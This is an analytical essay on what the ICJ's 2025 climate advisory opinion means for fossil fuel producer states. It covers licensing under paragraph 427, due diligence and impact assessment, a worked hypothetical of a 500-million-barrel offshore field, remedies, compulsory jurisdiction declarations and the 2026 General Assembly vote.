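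A producer state can argue for a much narrower reading, that the court said only that such conduct can be attributed to a state. Attributing conduct to a state does not make it unlawful. The court identified states' obligations in its answer to question (a), and its formal conclusions on that question contain no duty concerning production. At the start of paragraph 427, the court said it was dealing with "alleged difficulties in attributing actions or omissions to a State".

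The judges gave three examples of actual breaches in paragraph 444: a state that neglects its climate plan under the Paris Agreement, one that fails to regulate emissions and one that fails to carry out environmental impact assessments. They did not mention a state that licenses an oil field. In paragraph 429, they explained that scientists can work out each state's contribution to climate change, referring to data on states' emissions, but they gave no rule for dividing the emissions from an exported barrel of oil between seller and buyer.

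The narrow reading fits the passage's location in the opinion better than its wording. It was already clear that a licence from a ministry is an act of the state. An internationally wrongful act also requires a breach, so when the judges said that a failure to act through production or licensing may be such an act, they accepted that a state can breach its obligations in this way. Production therefore does not lie entirely outside a state's climate obligations.

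The more ambitious versions of the strong reading have less support. Hailes infers the presumption, which requires a step the court did not take, from a global carbon budget to a particular state's licence. van Asselt and Rao accept that the court neither declared all fossil fuel activity illegal nor announced a duty to phase it out, but they also say that it shifted the burden onto producer states to show that they are complying. The court did place a burden of that kind on states outside the climate treaties, which must demonstrate that their policies meet their customary obligations, but it did not place one on producers as such. A state that sued over a new oil field would probably still have to prove the breach.

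### The two judges who wanted more

Judge Cleveland was not satisfied with the answer to her question. She and Judge Dalveer Bhandari attached a joint declaration on fossil fuels to the opinion, writing that the court could have been "more forceful". In their view, "irreversible harm to the environment is inevitable" if states keep producing, licensing and subsidising fossil fuels at the current pace. Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, quotes their warning that "global production of fossil fuels is on a collision course" with the scientific consensus.

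The declaration supplies what paragraph 427 lacks, an account of what a producer state has to do. Its central claim, as Hailes reports it, is that the two judges found it "unimaginable" that states could meet their obligations without rapidly reducing fossil fuel production and eventually phasing it out. They went on to specific duties:

- National climate plans under the Paris Agreement must "address all fossil fuel production, licensing and subsidy activities" in a way that is consistent with 1.5°C.
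- States must adopt and enforce regulations that reduce the world's dependence on fossil fuels, including by phasing out their production and use.
- Before approving a project, a state must assess its downstream emissions as well as those from the site.
- States with more money and technology must move faster and further than others, and must help poorer states to make the transition.

The requirement for climate plans could matter most in practice, because a government could no longer submit a plan that covered only emissions within its borders and left out the coal it sold abroad.

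Judges Bhandari and Cleveland also each wrote separately. Bhandari thought that a state in breach would probably have to end practices that contribute directly to emissions, such as fossil fuel extraction and subsidies. Cleveland addressed several participants' concern that governments hesitate to close fossil fuel projects because foreign investors might sue them under investment treaties. She argued that arbitrators must interpret those treaties in light of states' climate obligations.

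The declaration gives the views of the two judges who signed it, out of fifteen, and not those of the court as a whole. Jones rightly says that declarations have less weight than the opinion but can still persuade. Lawyers may cite this one and later judges may adopt its reasoning, but a government can reject it without rejecting the court's opinion. Jones is less convincing in presenting the declaration as a further clarification that states must phase out fossil fuels, because the court had not said that they must.

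The declaration gives the narrow reading some support, because two judges who took part in the deliberations and wanted a clear statement on production did not think paragraph 427 was forceful enough. Every vote was unanimous, and although eleven judges attached texts of their own, producer states have no dissent to cite. They can, however, point out that Judges Charlesworth, Brant and Aurescu signed a different joint declaration with Judge Cleveland and did not sign this one. That is weak evidence, because a judge may have many reasons for not joining a colleague's text. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that the other thirteen judges agreed with a phase-out but left it unsaid.

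## When would granting a fossil fuel licence breach a state's obligations?

The judges accepted that a state can fail to protect the climate by granting an exploration licence, but they did not say which licences would amount to such a failure. The test comes from the duty to prevent environmental harm, which they explained in their answer to question (a). It depends on how carefully the state acted and sets no limit in barrels or tonnes. A licence granted carelessly is therefore much easier to condemn than one granted after careful consideration.

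In a hypothetical case, a wealthy coastal state that is still a party to the Paris Agreement is deciding whether to license an offshore field. Its geologists expect the field to yield 500 million barrels of oil, most of it for export. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Burning all 500 million barrels would release about 215 million tonnes, or an average of 8.6 million tonnes a year if production lasted 25 years.

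The Global Carbon Project, an international research group, estimated in November 2025 that the world could emit another 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2026 and keep an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The world emits roughly 42 billion tonnes a year, so about 130 billion would remain at the end of 2026. The field would use about 0.17 per cent of that remainder. Estimates of the budget vary widely, but even if only 50 billion tonnes remained, the field's share would be less than half a per cent.

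These percentages make the field look more compatible with the goal than it is. At the present rate, the world will use up the budget of 130 billion tonnes in about three years, probably before a newly licensed offshore field produces any oil. All of the field's emissions would then exceed the budget.

### Does one field create a risk of significant harm?

As with the smelter, the duty to prevent harm depends on how likely and serious the harm is. The judges also expect a state to consider the possible long-term effects of its present activities.

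The ministry in the example could not seriously contest the general risk, which the judges call "indisputably established" in the United Nations text. They also found that the greenhouse gases accumulating in the atmosphere are already causing significant harm. The duty continues after damage has occurred because there is a risk of more.

That risk is harder to connect with a single field, because the judges attributed it to the sum of all emitting activities over time, "not any specific emitting activity". This alone would help the ministry, but the duty also covers conduct that is insignificant in isolation, and states must assess the possible cumulative effects of the activities they plan. The ministry therefore has to consider the field's emissions together with everything else that its own country and the rest of the world emit.

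Another state would not have to prove that the field had caused damage. Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, welcomes this as a clarification. In earlier disputes over a pulp mill and a Costa Rican road, the court had seemed to suggest that a state that failed to take preventive steps breached its duty to prevent harm only if harm followed.

### What due diligence asks of the ministry

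To protect the climate, a state must adopt and enforce rules that include measures designed to achieve "deep, rapid, and sustained reductions" in emissions. The licence is easier to defend if a climate law requires the ministry to test each new field against a declining path for emissions and allows it to refuse. It is harder to defend if the petroleum law requires the ministry to maximise oil extraction and does not mention the climate. The rules must cover public as well as private operators, so a state cannot avoid its duty to regulate by giving the field to a national oil company, although the judges did not discuss such companies when they dealt with attribution.

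States must also actively seek the scientific information they need to judge the danger, and new knowledge can raise the standard they must meet. A poor country that lacks the means to obtain or act on this information may have an excuse, but the wealthy state in the example does not. It would struggle to defend relying on an old study that did not account for the shrinking carbon budget.

International standards count as well, including some non-binding ones, such as certain decisions of the annual climate conferences. *The ICJ’s application of customary international law to climate change mitigation* (Mayer, 2026) gives the example of the 2023 call to transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems. That call sets no date by which a particular country must stop licensing, so licensing one more field does not plainly contradict it. A government would still need to explain how opening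 a field that will produce for 25 years fits into a transition away from oil.

The court expects more of states that can do more. The judges placed countries on a spectrum, from developed states with large past emissions and ample resources to the least developed, and said that a country's obligations grow as its economy does. Foster reports that Judge Xue thought this distorted the basic structure of the climate treaties. The example state could forgo the field and still pay for its schools. A poor country with its first large oil discovery would have a better argument for going ahead, but the judges warned that limited means "cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption".

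The precautionary approach adds less here than it would for a newer danger, because the science on the main risk is settled. It still matters for narrower uncertainties. If the oil company promises to offset the field's emissions with carbon capture that may not work at the necessary scale, the ministry cannot use that uncertainty to postpone other measures.

The requirement to assess environmental impact is the most concrete element and probably the easiest to use against a ministry, because a missing assessment is much easier to prove than a bad policy. The judges considered it important that states assess "particularly significant" individual activities that contribute to emissions, and said a project's assessment may have to cover downstream effects. In the example, an assessment that covered only the platform would leave out all 215 million tonnes. Brunnée argues that failing to assess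 the risk could itself violate the duty to prevent.

Yet paragraph 298, which contains most of this, leaves states some discretion. The judges did not say how large an activity must be to count as particularly significant. They left the content of an assessment to national law and accepted that general procedures, covering many activities at once, may be reasonable for greenhouse gases. Foster suggests that a decision to reopen bidding for exploration across a country might call for such a general assessment. It would suit the exploration stage, when nobody knows how much oil a licence will yield and a ministry can only estimate a range.

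The judges also did not say what a ministry must do if an assessment shows high emissions. They expected assessments to reveal ways of reducing a project's emissions, but they did not say that a project with high emissions must not proceed. A government could publish the figure of 215 million tonnes, grant the licence anyway and still meet the procedural requirement. Any challenge would then have to rest on the other elements.

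Finally, a state must sometimes notify and consult other states in good faith. The judges thought this particularly warranted when an activity significantly affects collective efforts on climate change, such as a change in policy on exploiting resources linked to emissions. Foster considers this directly relevant to decisions on oil and gas permits. A government that ended a national ban on exploration without telling other states would fit the judges' example well. It is less clear whether licensing one field in a long-established oil province would fit, or which states the government would have to consult, since the climate affects every country.

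The court did not specify how much weight each element carries. It said that they offer guidance "individually and in combination", so a judge would have to decide how far a good assessment makes up for a weak climate law. The court also said that whether a state has met them "should be determined objectively", so a ministry's sincere belief that it took enough care is not sufficient.

### The 1.5°C goal and national climate plans

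Parties to the Paris Agreement also have treaty obligations. The agreement's text commits them to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The judges nonetheless called 1.5°C the "primary temperature goal", because the parties had endorsed it in later conference decisions, which the judges treated as agreements about what the treaty means. In *The ICJ and the UN Climate Regime* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), Christina Voigt, a law professor at the University of Oslo, calls this one of the most surprising parts of the opinion. She also points out that governments may find it harder to reach consensus at future conferences if a court can later read a non-binding decision as a binding interpretation.

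Each party must submit a national climate plan every five years. The judges held that governments have only limited discretion over what goes in it, rejecting some participants' argument that they could put in what they liked. Each plan must be more demanding than the last, reflect the country's "highest possible ambition" and be capable of making an adequate contribution to the 1.5°C goal. A government must then take measures reasonably capable of meeting its own targets, although it does not have to guarantee success. The judges applied the "stringent" standard of due diligence both to writing the plan and to carrying it out.

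Avila, Campos and colleagues (2026), in a set of notes for climate litigators, distinguish lawsuits over an "ambition gap", where a government's targets are too weak, from lawsuits over an "implementation gap", where its measures fall short of its targets. The licence in the example could be evidence of an implementation gap if the platform's own emissions put the national target out of reach, or of an ambition gap if the government set a weak target to protect its oil industry.

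However, the plan would not cover most of the field's carbon. Countries normally report the emissions from their own territory, so the country that burns the oil counts its emissions. The example state could meet an ambitious domestic target while exporting nearly all of the 215 million tonnes. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland would have required national plans to cover production, but the court did not. The customary duty is therefore a better basis for challenging an export licence, because it applies to activities under the state's jurisdiction, including drilling for oil that will be burned abroad.

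The 1.5°C goal is also difficult to apply to one country because the judges said that all countries' plans together must be capable of achieving it. According to a UN report of October 2026, the world will be 2.6°C warmer than in pre-industrial times by 2100 even if every country keeps its promises (Borenstein 2026, *UN projections say world is losing ground*). The plans are therefore inadequate as a group, but this projection does not show which countries' plans fall short. An Oxford article, *The International Court of Justice on the mitigation obligations*, finds that the court made the treaty's obligations more precise, but that oversight and review still depend mainly on what each country determines for itself.

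### If the state has left the treaties

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the UN's framework convention on climate change in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Until then it still has the convention's more general obligations, including developed countries' duty to adopt policies that limit emissions. The judges said that adopting a policy as a mere formality does not fulfil that duty.

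Leaving both treaties would not release the United States from customary international law, which applies equally to every state. ASIL's *The ICJ’s Opinion on Climate Change* observes that the customary obligations largely mirror those under the Paris Agreement. The judges interpreted treaty and custom in light of each other, so how states carry out the climate treaties helps show what due diligence requires of every state, including those that never joined or have left.

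Joining the climate treaties still makes a practical difference. A state that complies with them fully and in good faith has a good argument that it is also meeting its customary duties, because the judges said such compliance "suggests" it substantially does. They did not call it proof, and four of them wrote separately that compliance creates no automatic presumption. A state outside the treaties can make a similar argument if it cooperates with the parties in an equivalent way. Otherwise, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies conform to custom.

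If the United States licensed the 500-million-barrel field, it would have no current Paris plan to cite in its defence. It would have to justify its policies directly, after a year in which its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, far more than any other country's, according to the UN report. Foster wonders whether the judges meant to reverse the usual burden of proof, under which the state alleging a breach must prove it. If they did, that could decide a close case, because the government that grants a licence holds much of the evidence about its decision.

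The court did not say whether leaving the climate treaties itself breaches the duty to cooperate. In Verfassungsblog's *When Custom Binds All States* (2025), Markus Gehring attributes this omission to judicial restraint, but he finds it difficult to see how a non-party could comply with customary international law without at least working closely with the parties. The court did say that states need not conclude treaties but must make good faith efforts to arrive at some appropriate form of collective action. A government that left one arrangement and proposed no other would have trouble showing that it had made such efforts.

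### "Our share is tiny"

A producer could argue that the field is too small for its licence to breach the state's duty, because the whole field would add less than two days' worth of the world's current carbon dioxide emissions. The court rejected that conclusion when it applied the duty to cumulative harm. Brunnée notes that the European Court of Human Rights took the same view in 2024 in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a case brought by older Swiss women, and concludes that the "drop in the ocean" argument no longer works.

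How small the share looks also depends on what it is compared with. If the example state emits 45 million tonnes a year at home, the field's 215 million tonnes equal nearly five years of its domestic emissions. A ministry that works hard to reduce domestic emissions cannot easily call that amount negligible.

But rejecting this defence does not make the licence unlawful, because emitting greenhouse gases is not wrongful in itself. The field's size still helps determine whether it is "particularly significant" and so needs its own assessment, and it would also matter to any compensation claim.

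### "Someone else would supply the oil"

A state's better defence is that refusing the licence would achieve nothing because another country would pump the oil instead. The judges did not discuss how oil producers replace one another, so the answer to this defence has to come from their general reasoning.

As economics, the defence is partly right. When one producer holds back, the price of oil rises a little. Other producers then sell more, but some buyers also use less. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that other producers replaced 60 of every 100 barrels left in the ground. Refusing the licence would then avoid 86 million tonnes of emissions, not 215 million. For it to avoid none, other producers would have to replace every barrel without any rise in price, which is an unlikely assumption for a ministry to make without evidence. (If the replacement oil took more energy to extract,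 the saving would be smaller.)

This argument is weaker as law. The court rejected a similar excuse in its 2007 judgment on the genocide in Bosnia, which the climate opinion quotes on the meaning of due diligence. A state that had failed to act could not escape responsibility by proving that its best efforts would have failed anyway, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. Preventing genocide is a different duty, but the reasoning fits the oil market well, because no producer would ever have to stop if each could use the others' willingness to drill as an excuse.

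The judges said that uncoordinated efforts by individual states "may not lead to a meaningful result" to explain why states must cooperate. A producing state could cite this remark to argue that its own restraint would be useless without the other producers, but it can expect a judge to ask what it has done to persuade them to join. Its defence is stronger if it has proposed shared limits on new fields and others have refused, but close to worthless if it has opposed such limits at climate conferences.

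The ministry could still properly consider the effect of replacement oil in the impact assessment by estimating the field's net emissions and explaining its assumptions. This may reduce the harm that the ministry has to weigh, but it must still weigh that harm.

### Did the court give judges enough to decide a case?

Benoit Mayer, of the University of Reading, thinks the judges gave no clear method for telling whether a state has complied, although they said that due diligence should be determined objectively. They called the standard stringent and said that it varies with national capability. Those statements largely repeat principles from the climate treaties, and governments on opposite sides of a negotiation can both quote them.

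One possible method is to work out each country's fair share of the global effort. The Dutch supreme court did something like this in *Urgenda* in 2019, when it held that the Netherlands had to cut its emissions to 25 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020. Few courts have followed it, mostly because they thought that setting a target was beyond a judge's role or competence. Judge Nolte similarly argued, in a declaration attached to the climate opinion, that deriving fixed numerical obligations from customary international law alone would draw courts into climate policy.

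Mayer finds hints in the opinion of a different method, in which a judge would look at a range of indications, such as whether the state has long-term goals, policies that match them and proper impact assessments. Repeated failures would create a presumption that the state is not acting with due diligence, which the state could try to rebut. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned this way in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, based on "critical lacunae" in Switzerland's conduct.

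On this reading, a licence is never a breach by itself. It is one piece of evidence about a state's whole record, which also includes its forests, farms and waste, because about a third of global greenhouse gas emissions do not come from fossil fuels. Mayer adds that no treaty prohibits licensing and that states' general practice does not suggest that producing fossil fuels is unlawful.

The court's reasoning has a related weakness. Customary law depends on state practice, and many states license oil fields, but the judges did not survey what states do. They deduced the climate duty from broader duties in the court's earlier cases, and even Gehring, who admires the result, notes that this part of the analysis is short. The deduction is still reasonable, because a general rule does not need separate proof for every substance that causes harm. But it gives less support to more specific duties,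 and a customary ban on new licences would need far more support in state practice than the court showed.

*Advisory proceedings on climate change* (Mayer, 2026) is more sharply critical, and its criticism covers the opinions of all three international courts that have dealt with the subject. Mayer writes that the courts struggle to reach findings that are "neither obvious nor dubious" and provide no benchmarks for what a specific state must do. Mayer blames the requests more than the judges, because governments asked for more than international courts can deliver, and worries that the strain could damage the courts' authority.

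Voigt and Foster think much better of the opinion. Voigt, who had argued for much the same reading since 2016, praises its clarity and sums up its treatment of national plans as "Nothing is voluntary!" Governments could previously describe the content of their plans as a matter for them alone, but the court rejected that view in terms a national judge can apply. Foster calls the opinion "diligent and reasoned" and finds in it tests like those of administrative law, such as whether a measure is reasonably capable of achieving its stated aim. Judges routinely use such tests to review government decisions without making the policy themselves.

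This answers part of Mayer's complaint well, because a judge does not need a national carbon budget to see that a ministry ignored downstream emissions or that its policies could not meet its targets. The court also said that states may have to answer separately for procedural and substantive obligations, which supports Brunnée's view that failing to carry out an assessment can be a breach even if the rest of the country's record is good. Mayer's method of looking at the whole record seems too forgiving here.

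Mayer is more persuasive about the careful producer. Suppose the example state assesses the field's downstream emissions, consults its neighbours, meets a demanding domestic target and then grants the licence because it believes the world will need the oil. Hailes, who sees a nascent presumption against expanding production, would expect that state to lose unless it could justify the field against the 1.5°C goal. Under Mayer's approach, the state would probably win. To choose between them, a judge would have to decide whether the goal still leaves room for any new field and, if so, which countries may open one. The court told states to cooperate on emission targets or on "a methodology for determining contributions of individual States". States have not agreed on a methodology, so a judge would have to divide any remaining room among them, a task Judge Nolte thought courts should leave to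 governments.

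## What follows from a breach, and who can enforce it?

A state that breaches an international obligation must remedy the breach even if nobody sues it. The judges unanimously applied that general rule to the climate. In the United Nations text of the opinion, they say that the state must keep performing the obligation and stop the breach. It may also have to repair the damage and guarantee that it will not repeat the breach.

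Some governments argued that the climate treaties replaced these rules with milder procedures, such as the Paris Agreement's compliance committee. The judges noted that the committee's terms make it "non-adversarial and non-punitive" and that it cannot settle disputes or provide remedies. They also found that the agreement's article on loss and damage, which creates no liability itself, does not affect liability under the general rules.

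### Would the state have to cancel the licence?

The remedy that most threatens a producer state is the possible duty in paragraph 447 to revoke the measures that constitute the wrongful act. Foster infers that a state might have to cancel oil and gas licences.

The remedy depends largely on what was wrong with the licence. If no careful government could have reconciled the field with the state's obligations, the licence is itself the wrongful measure and must be revoked. If the ministry's only fault was to leave downstream emissions out of its assessment, it could argue that a proper assessment would end the breach and that the licence could remain in force.

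The court's judgment in *Pulp Mills* gives the ministry some support. The judges found that Uruguay had failed to inform and notify Argentina properly before authorising the mills, but they refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill that was operating. They treated their finding of a breach as sufficient satisfaction. An exploration licence is easier to undo than a working mill, though, so a court might at least expect the ministry to suspend drilling until it had done the assessment.

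The breach may also lie in the state's climate policy as a whole. The judges said such a state may have to use all means at its disposal to reduce emissions, to the extent needed to comply. The state would still have some choice in how to do this, and could keep the field open while making deeper cuts elsewhere.

Cessation applies only while a breach continues, so an expired licence leaves nothing to revoke. Cancelling a current licence may be expensive, because the oil company could claim compensation under its contract or an investment treaty. The expense would not excuse the state from its duty to other states, but it gives the government a strong reason to prefer a new assessment instead of cancelling.

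### Why compensation needs proof of damage and a breach does not

As with the careless smelter permit, the state's conduct is itself the breach, so a complaining state can demand that the conduct stop without proving any loss.

Reparation is different because its purpose is to undo damage. It can take three forms:

- Restitution restores what existed before, for instance by rebuilding infrastructure or reviving an ecosystem.
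- Compensation covers losses that restitution cannot make good, including damage to the environment itself.
- Satisfaction acknowledges the wrong, for example through an apology or a court's declaration that the state broke the law.

To obtain compensation, a state must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its loss. Some participants had argued that this was impossible for climate change, while others wanted the court to presume the link. The judges rejected both positions. They acknowledged that the link is "more tenuous" than with local pollution but thought the existing test was flexible enough for climate cases.

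The judges divided the test into two steps. The first, attribution in the scientific sense, is whether human-caused climate change produced the event or trend that did the damage. They said that science can often settle this, and cited data from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change linking human influence to increases in heatwaves, flooding and drought. The second step is how much of the damage is due to a particular state, which a claimant has to establish on the facts of its own case.

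The second step is much harder. Suppose a flood does $1 billion of damage to an island, and scientists attribute $400 million of that to climate change. Suppose also that buyers had already burned all the oil from the 500-million-barrel field in the earlier example. The resulting 215 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be about 0.008 per cent of the roughly 2.6 trillion tonnes that people have emitted since 1850. If the damage were split in proportion to emissions, a method the court did not prescribe, the field's share of the $400 million would be about $33,000.

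A claim over a country's whole history of emissions would be larger. A country with one per cent of the world's total would account for $4 million of the damage from the same flood. But the island could recover only for damage caused by a breach, and as Foster notes, not all of a state's emissions are unlawful. The island would have to compare the actual damage with the damage that would have occurred if the government had exercised due diligence. In a case about an oil licence, the producer would repeat its argument that other countries would have supplied the oil.

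The judges said that if the extent of the damage is uncertain, a court may exceptionally award a "global sum", a single figure within the range that the evidence supports. The ICJ did this in 2022, when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for damage during the Congo wars. Foster points out that Congo had asked for about $13 billion.

### Can one state be sued without the others?

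The judges said that an injured state may pursue any state whose wrongful act damaged the climate, even though many states contribute to climate change. A small island therefore does not have to sue every major emitter at once. The judges again relied on the Uganda case, this time for the principle that a court can allocate responsibility for parts of an injury among those who caused it.

Foster sees a possible obstacle in the *Monetary Gold* rule, named after a 1954 judgment about gold that German forces had taken from Rome. The court refused to decide who should receive the gold because it would first have had to decide whether Albania, which was not a party to the case, had wronged Italy. A producer state could similarly argue that the court cannot assess its fuel exports without judging the countries that burned the fuel.

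The objection should fail against a claim about a licence, because the court can decide whether a ministry was careless in granting it without deciding whether the fuel's buyers were careless too. The court did something similar in 1992, when it let Nauru sue Australia alone over phosphate mining, although Britain and New Zealand had shared in administering the island. The objection has more force at the compensation stage, where dividing responsibility for the damage could require the judges to assess the conduct of absent states.

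### Who may complain?

The judges held that states owe their climate obligations under customary international law to all states (obligations *erga omnes*), since all have an interest in protecting shared resources such as the atmosphere. Under each climate treaty, a state owes its main obligations to all the other parties. Any state to which an obligation is owed may invoke a breach, even if it has suffered no damage.

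An uninjured state can demand that the offender stop the breach and guarantee not to repeat it. It can also demand reparation on behalf of the injured states, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

Lawyers once doubted that obligations owed to all had much practical use. Papadaki's *In a general manner*, a reflection on the climate opinion a year later, quotes the scholar Hugh Thirlway, who suggested in 1990 that, genocide aside, they might be an "empty gesture". States have since brought several cases to enforce such obligations under treaties, including one by Canada and the Netherlands against Syria over torture. According to Foster, scholars think the climate opinion is the first in which the court has confirmed that any state may invoke a breach of an obligation owed to all.

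This could matter for Vanuatu, which has not accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. Liechtenstein and Costa Rica, which helped draft the request, have accepted it with almost no conditions. Either could ask the court to order a producer to stop a breach and compensate Vanuatu, but only if the producer had also accepted jurisdiction, because a legal interest in the obligation does not replace consent.

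### Which producers have accepted the court's jurisdiction?

Compulsory jurisdiction applies only between states that have accepted it in advance by declaration, and about 75 of the UN's 193 members have a declaration in force. The table draws on the texts filed under the ICJ's Statute and on the Centre for International Law's *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2019), which the centre updated in December 2024.

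| Producer | Accepts compulsory jurisdiction? | Conditions that could affect a climate claim |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | None, because there is no declaration |
| China | No | None, because there is no declaration |
| Russia | No | None, because there is no declaration |
| Saudi Arabia | No | None, because there is no declaration |
| Iran | Only for disputes about the immunity of states and their property | Excludes climate claims |
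| Canada | Yes | Excludes claims by Commonwealth members and events before 10 May 1994; requires six months' written notice |
| Australia | Yes | Excludes claimants that accepted jurisdiction less than 12 months before filing, and disputes over exploiting contested maritime areas |
| Norway | Yes | Applies the limits in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and in Norway's declarations under it, to law of the sea disputes |

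States therefore cannot use this procedure against the four largest producers that have no declaration. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it over American support for armed rebels.

The conditions also exclude many of the most likely claimants. Canada excludes disputes with other Commonwealth members, so Vanuatu, Tuvalu and most other Pacific island states could not sue it this way. India, a major coal producer, excludes disputes with both current and former Commonwealth members. Poland, which also mines coal, excludes all disputes about environmental protection.

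Because acceptance is reciprocal, a respondent can rely on the claimant's conditions as well as its own. Barbados's declaration, for example, excludes disputes with other Commonwealth members. Australia could use that exclusion to block a claim by Barbados, even though Australia's own declaration doesn't contain one.

States can also change the terms on which they accept the Court's jurisdiction. Canada reserves the right to add new exclusions with immediate effect and requires six months' notice of any claim. A government with such terms that learned of a coming climate case could therefore try to exclude it before the claimant was allowed to file.

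A state can sometimes be sued at the court without a declaration in force. The United Nations lists Brazil's declaration as ended, but Brazil belongs to the Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 treaty whose members accept the court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with one another. Haiti and the Dominican Republic are also members, so these two Caribbean states may be able to sue Brazil, a large oil producer.

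The climate treaties do not by themselves commit states to go to court. Under Article 14 of the UN's framework convention, which the Paris Agreement also adopts, a state must accept the court's jurisdiction only if it has made a separate declaration to that effect, and only towards other states that have done the same. Hardly any states have made one, and none of the producers in the table has. Without these declarations, if negotiations fail, a party can insist only on conciliation, which ends in a recommendation.

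The law of the sea convention is more promising because its members accept binding procedures for many disputes, though often before a tribunal other than the ICJ. A claimant would have to frame its case around harm to the sea. The United States never joined the convention (Payne, 2025, *Unpacking the ICJ's Recent Opinion on Climate Change*).

### One claim, from filing to remedy

Suppose the wealthy coastal state has licensed its 500-million-barrel field after assessing only the emissions from the platform. It has accepted the court's jurisdiction on the same terms as Australia, and no other state disputes its claim to the waters. The claimant is the Marshall Islands, a low-lying Pacific state outside the Commonwealth that filed its own declaration accepting jurisdiction in 2013.

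Before filing a case, the Marshall Islands should write to the producing state to object to the fossil fuel licence and ask for its withdrawal, then wait for a refusal. In 2016 the court dismissed the islands' nuclear disarmament cases against India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom because it found that no dispute had existed when they filed.

After the islands file, the producer would probably contest jurisdiction. The 12-month condition would not help it, because the islands accepted jurisdiction long ago. It could invoke the islands' own condition that the dispute must concern events after 17 September 1991. This would hardly affect a claim about a recent licence, but it would matter a great deal if the islands also claimed for a century of emissions.

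The islands could ask for provisional measures, binding orders that protect the parties' rights until judgment. To get them, the islands would have to show a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. The producer would answer that no oil will flow for years, and at the exploration stage that argument might well succeed.

On the merits, the islands' best evidence would be the producer's failure to assess downstream emissions. They would also present any evidence of weak climate laws or inadequate targets. Payne notes that an advisory opinion indicates how the same judges would probably rule in a contentious case, so the islands would start with the law largely settled in their favour. They would still have to prove the facts, and the producer could defend its policies as a whole.

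If the claimants won, the judges would declare that the state had breached its obligations. They could order it to carry out a full assessment and suspend the licence in the meantime, or to revoke the licence if they found that granting it was unlawful. Compensation would be close to nothing, because nobody would yet have burned any of the oil. A claim for money would have to concern the producer's earlier conduct, and causation would be hard to prove.

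Foster thinks a prudent claimant should expect no more than a declaration and perhaps a global sum. But in a challenge to a new licence, even a declaration would be useful, because it would be a binding finding against a named government while there was still time to leave the oil in the ground.

The producer might still ignore the judgment. The UN Charter allows the winning state to take the matter to the Security Council, but the council does not have to act and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

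### Did the court avoid the question?

Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf thought the court should have gone much further. In a separate opinion, he argued that the judges rewrote question (b), on the legal consequences of causing harm, while claiming only to interpret it. The assembly wanted to know what certain states owed to the countries they had harmed, but the court gave it an account of the rules that apply to any state in breach, which Yusuf compared to a "scholarly dissertation".

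Papadaki agrees that the court's reading is hard to reconcile with the request's wording and its origins among vulnerable states. The judges chose five phrases in question (b) to interpret, but not "future generations".

The judges explained in paragraphs 106 to 108 that the responsibility of individual states must be assessed case by case, and that a general answer would not prejudge future claims.

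The Court had good reason to refuse to name offenders. No government had come to The Hague to defend its record against specific charges, and many had never agreed to be sued. A finding against them would have been close to a trial without consent, which critics of advisory proceedings have feared since the Eastern Carelia case.

It is a weaker reason for saying so little about how to divide responsibility. The judges could have explained, without naming any state, whether a state's share should follow its emissions since 1850 or only those since its obligations began, and how an exporter and its customers should split responsibility for emissions from the same barrel of oil. Every claimant will need those answers. Judge Nolte, who had the opposite worry that courts would do too much, also thought the opinion could raise "false hopes" by understating how hard such cases would be.

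Papadaki is less critical, arguing that general answers can be useful because later bodies can build on them. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and clarifies international law, is already doing so. In a report for the commission's new work on reparation, the special rapporteur cautiously reads the opinion as suggesting that global sums suit climate damage particularly well. The commission's work on due diligence also draws on the opinion, though Papadaki finds that the report on that topic does not yet specify the factors a judge should apply.

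## What has the opinion changed for fossil fuel producers?

By December 2026, governments, judges and campaigners were citing the opinion, but it is much harder to show that it had changed what any producer state did with its oil, gas or coal. A citation by itself is weak evidence of such a change, because a court or ministry can quote the opinion in support of a decision it would have made anyway.

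### The vote in the General Assembly

The clearest effect so far is diplomatic. On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/263 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. In it, the Assembly welcomed the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" and called on all states to comply with their climate obligations "as identified by the Court". The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen.

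Three years earlier, the assembly had sent its question to the court without a vote and with 132 sponsors. The resolution on the court's answer had 63 sponsors, according to the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis*. The United States had tried to get that resolution withdrawn before the vote, the Associated Press reported in *UN votes to support strong action on climate change*, carried by Arab News. The Italian magazine Internazionale, in *Obbligati ad agire* (2026), read the result as a sign of American isolation.

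Fossil fuel producers were divided over the UN resolution backing the opinion. Health Policy Watch's *UN Backs Landmark ICJ Climate Crisis Ruling Defying US and Petrostates* reported that many of the largest producers opposed it. This is right for oil, since the three largest producers, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia, all voted against. But China, by far the largest coal producer, voted in favour, and the United Nations voting record shows that Australia, Brazil, Canada, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom did too. India, Iraq, Kuwait, Nigeria and Qatar abstained.

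The United States rejected the court's reasoning as well as the resolution. Its representative called the duty to prevent significant harm to the global climate "a legally wrong conclusion" that would interfere with each state's right to manage its own energy policy, according to UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), an automatic record of the debate. She also said the climate treaties were the only source of states' climate obligations, an argument that Saudi Arabia also made and the judges had already rejected.

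A state that objects persistently while a customary rule is forming can sometimes avoid being bound by it. The United States may want to keep that argument available. But it would have to show that it objected before the rule existed, and the judges traced the duty to prevent environmental harm back through decades of earlier cases.

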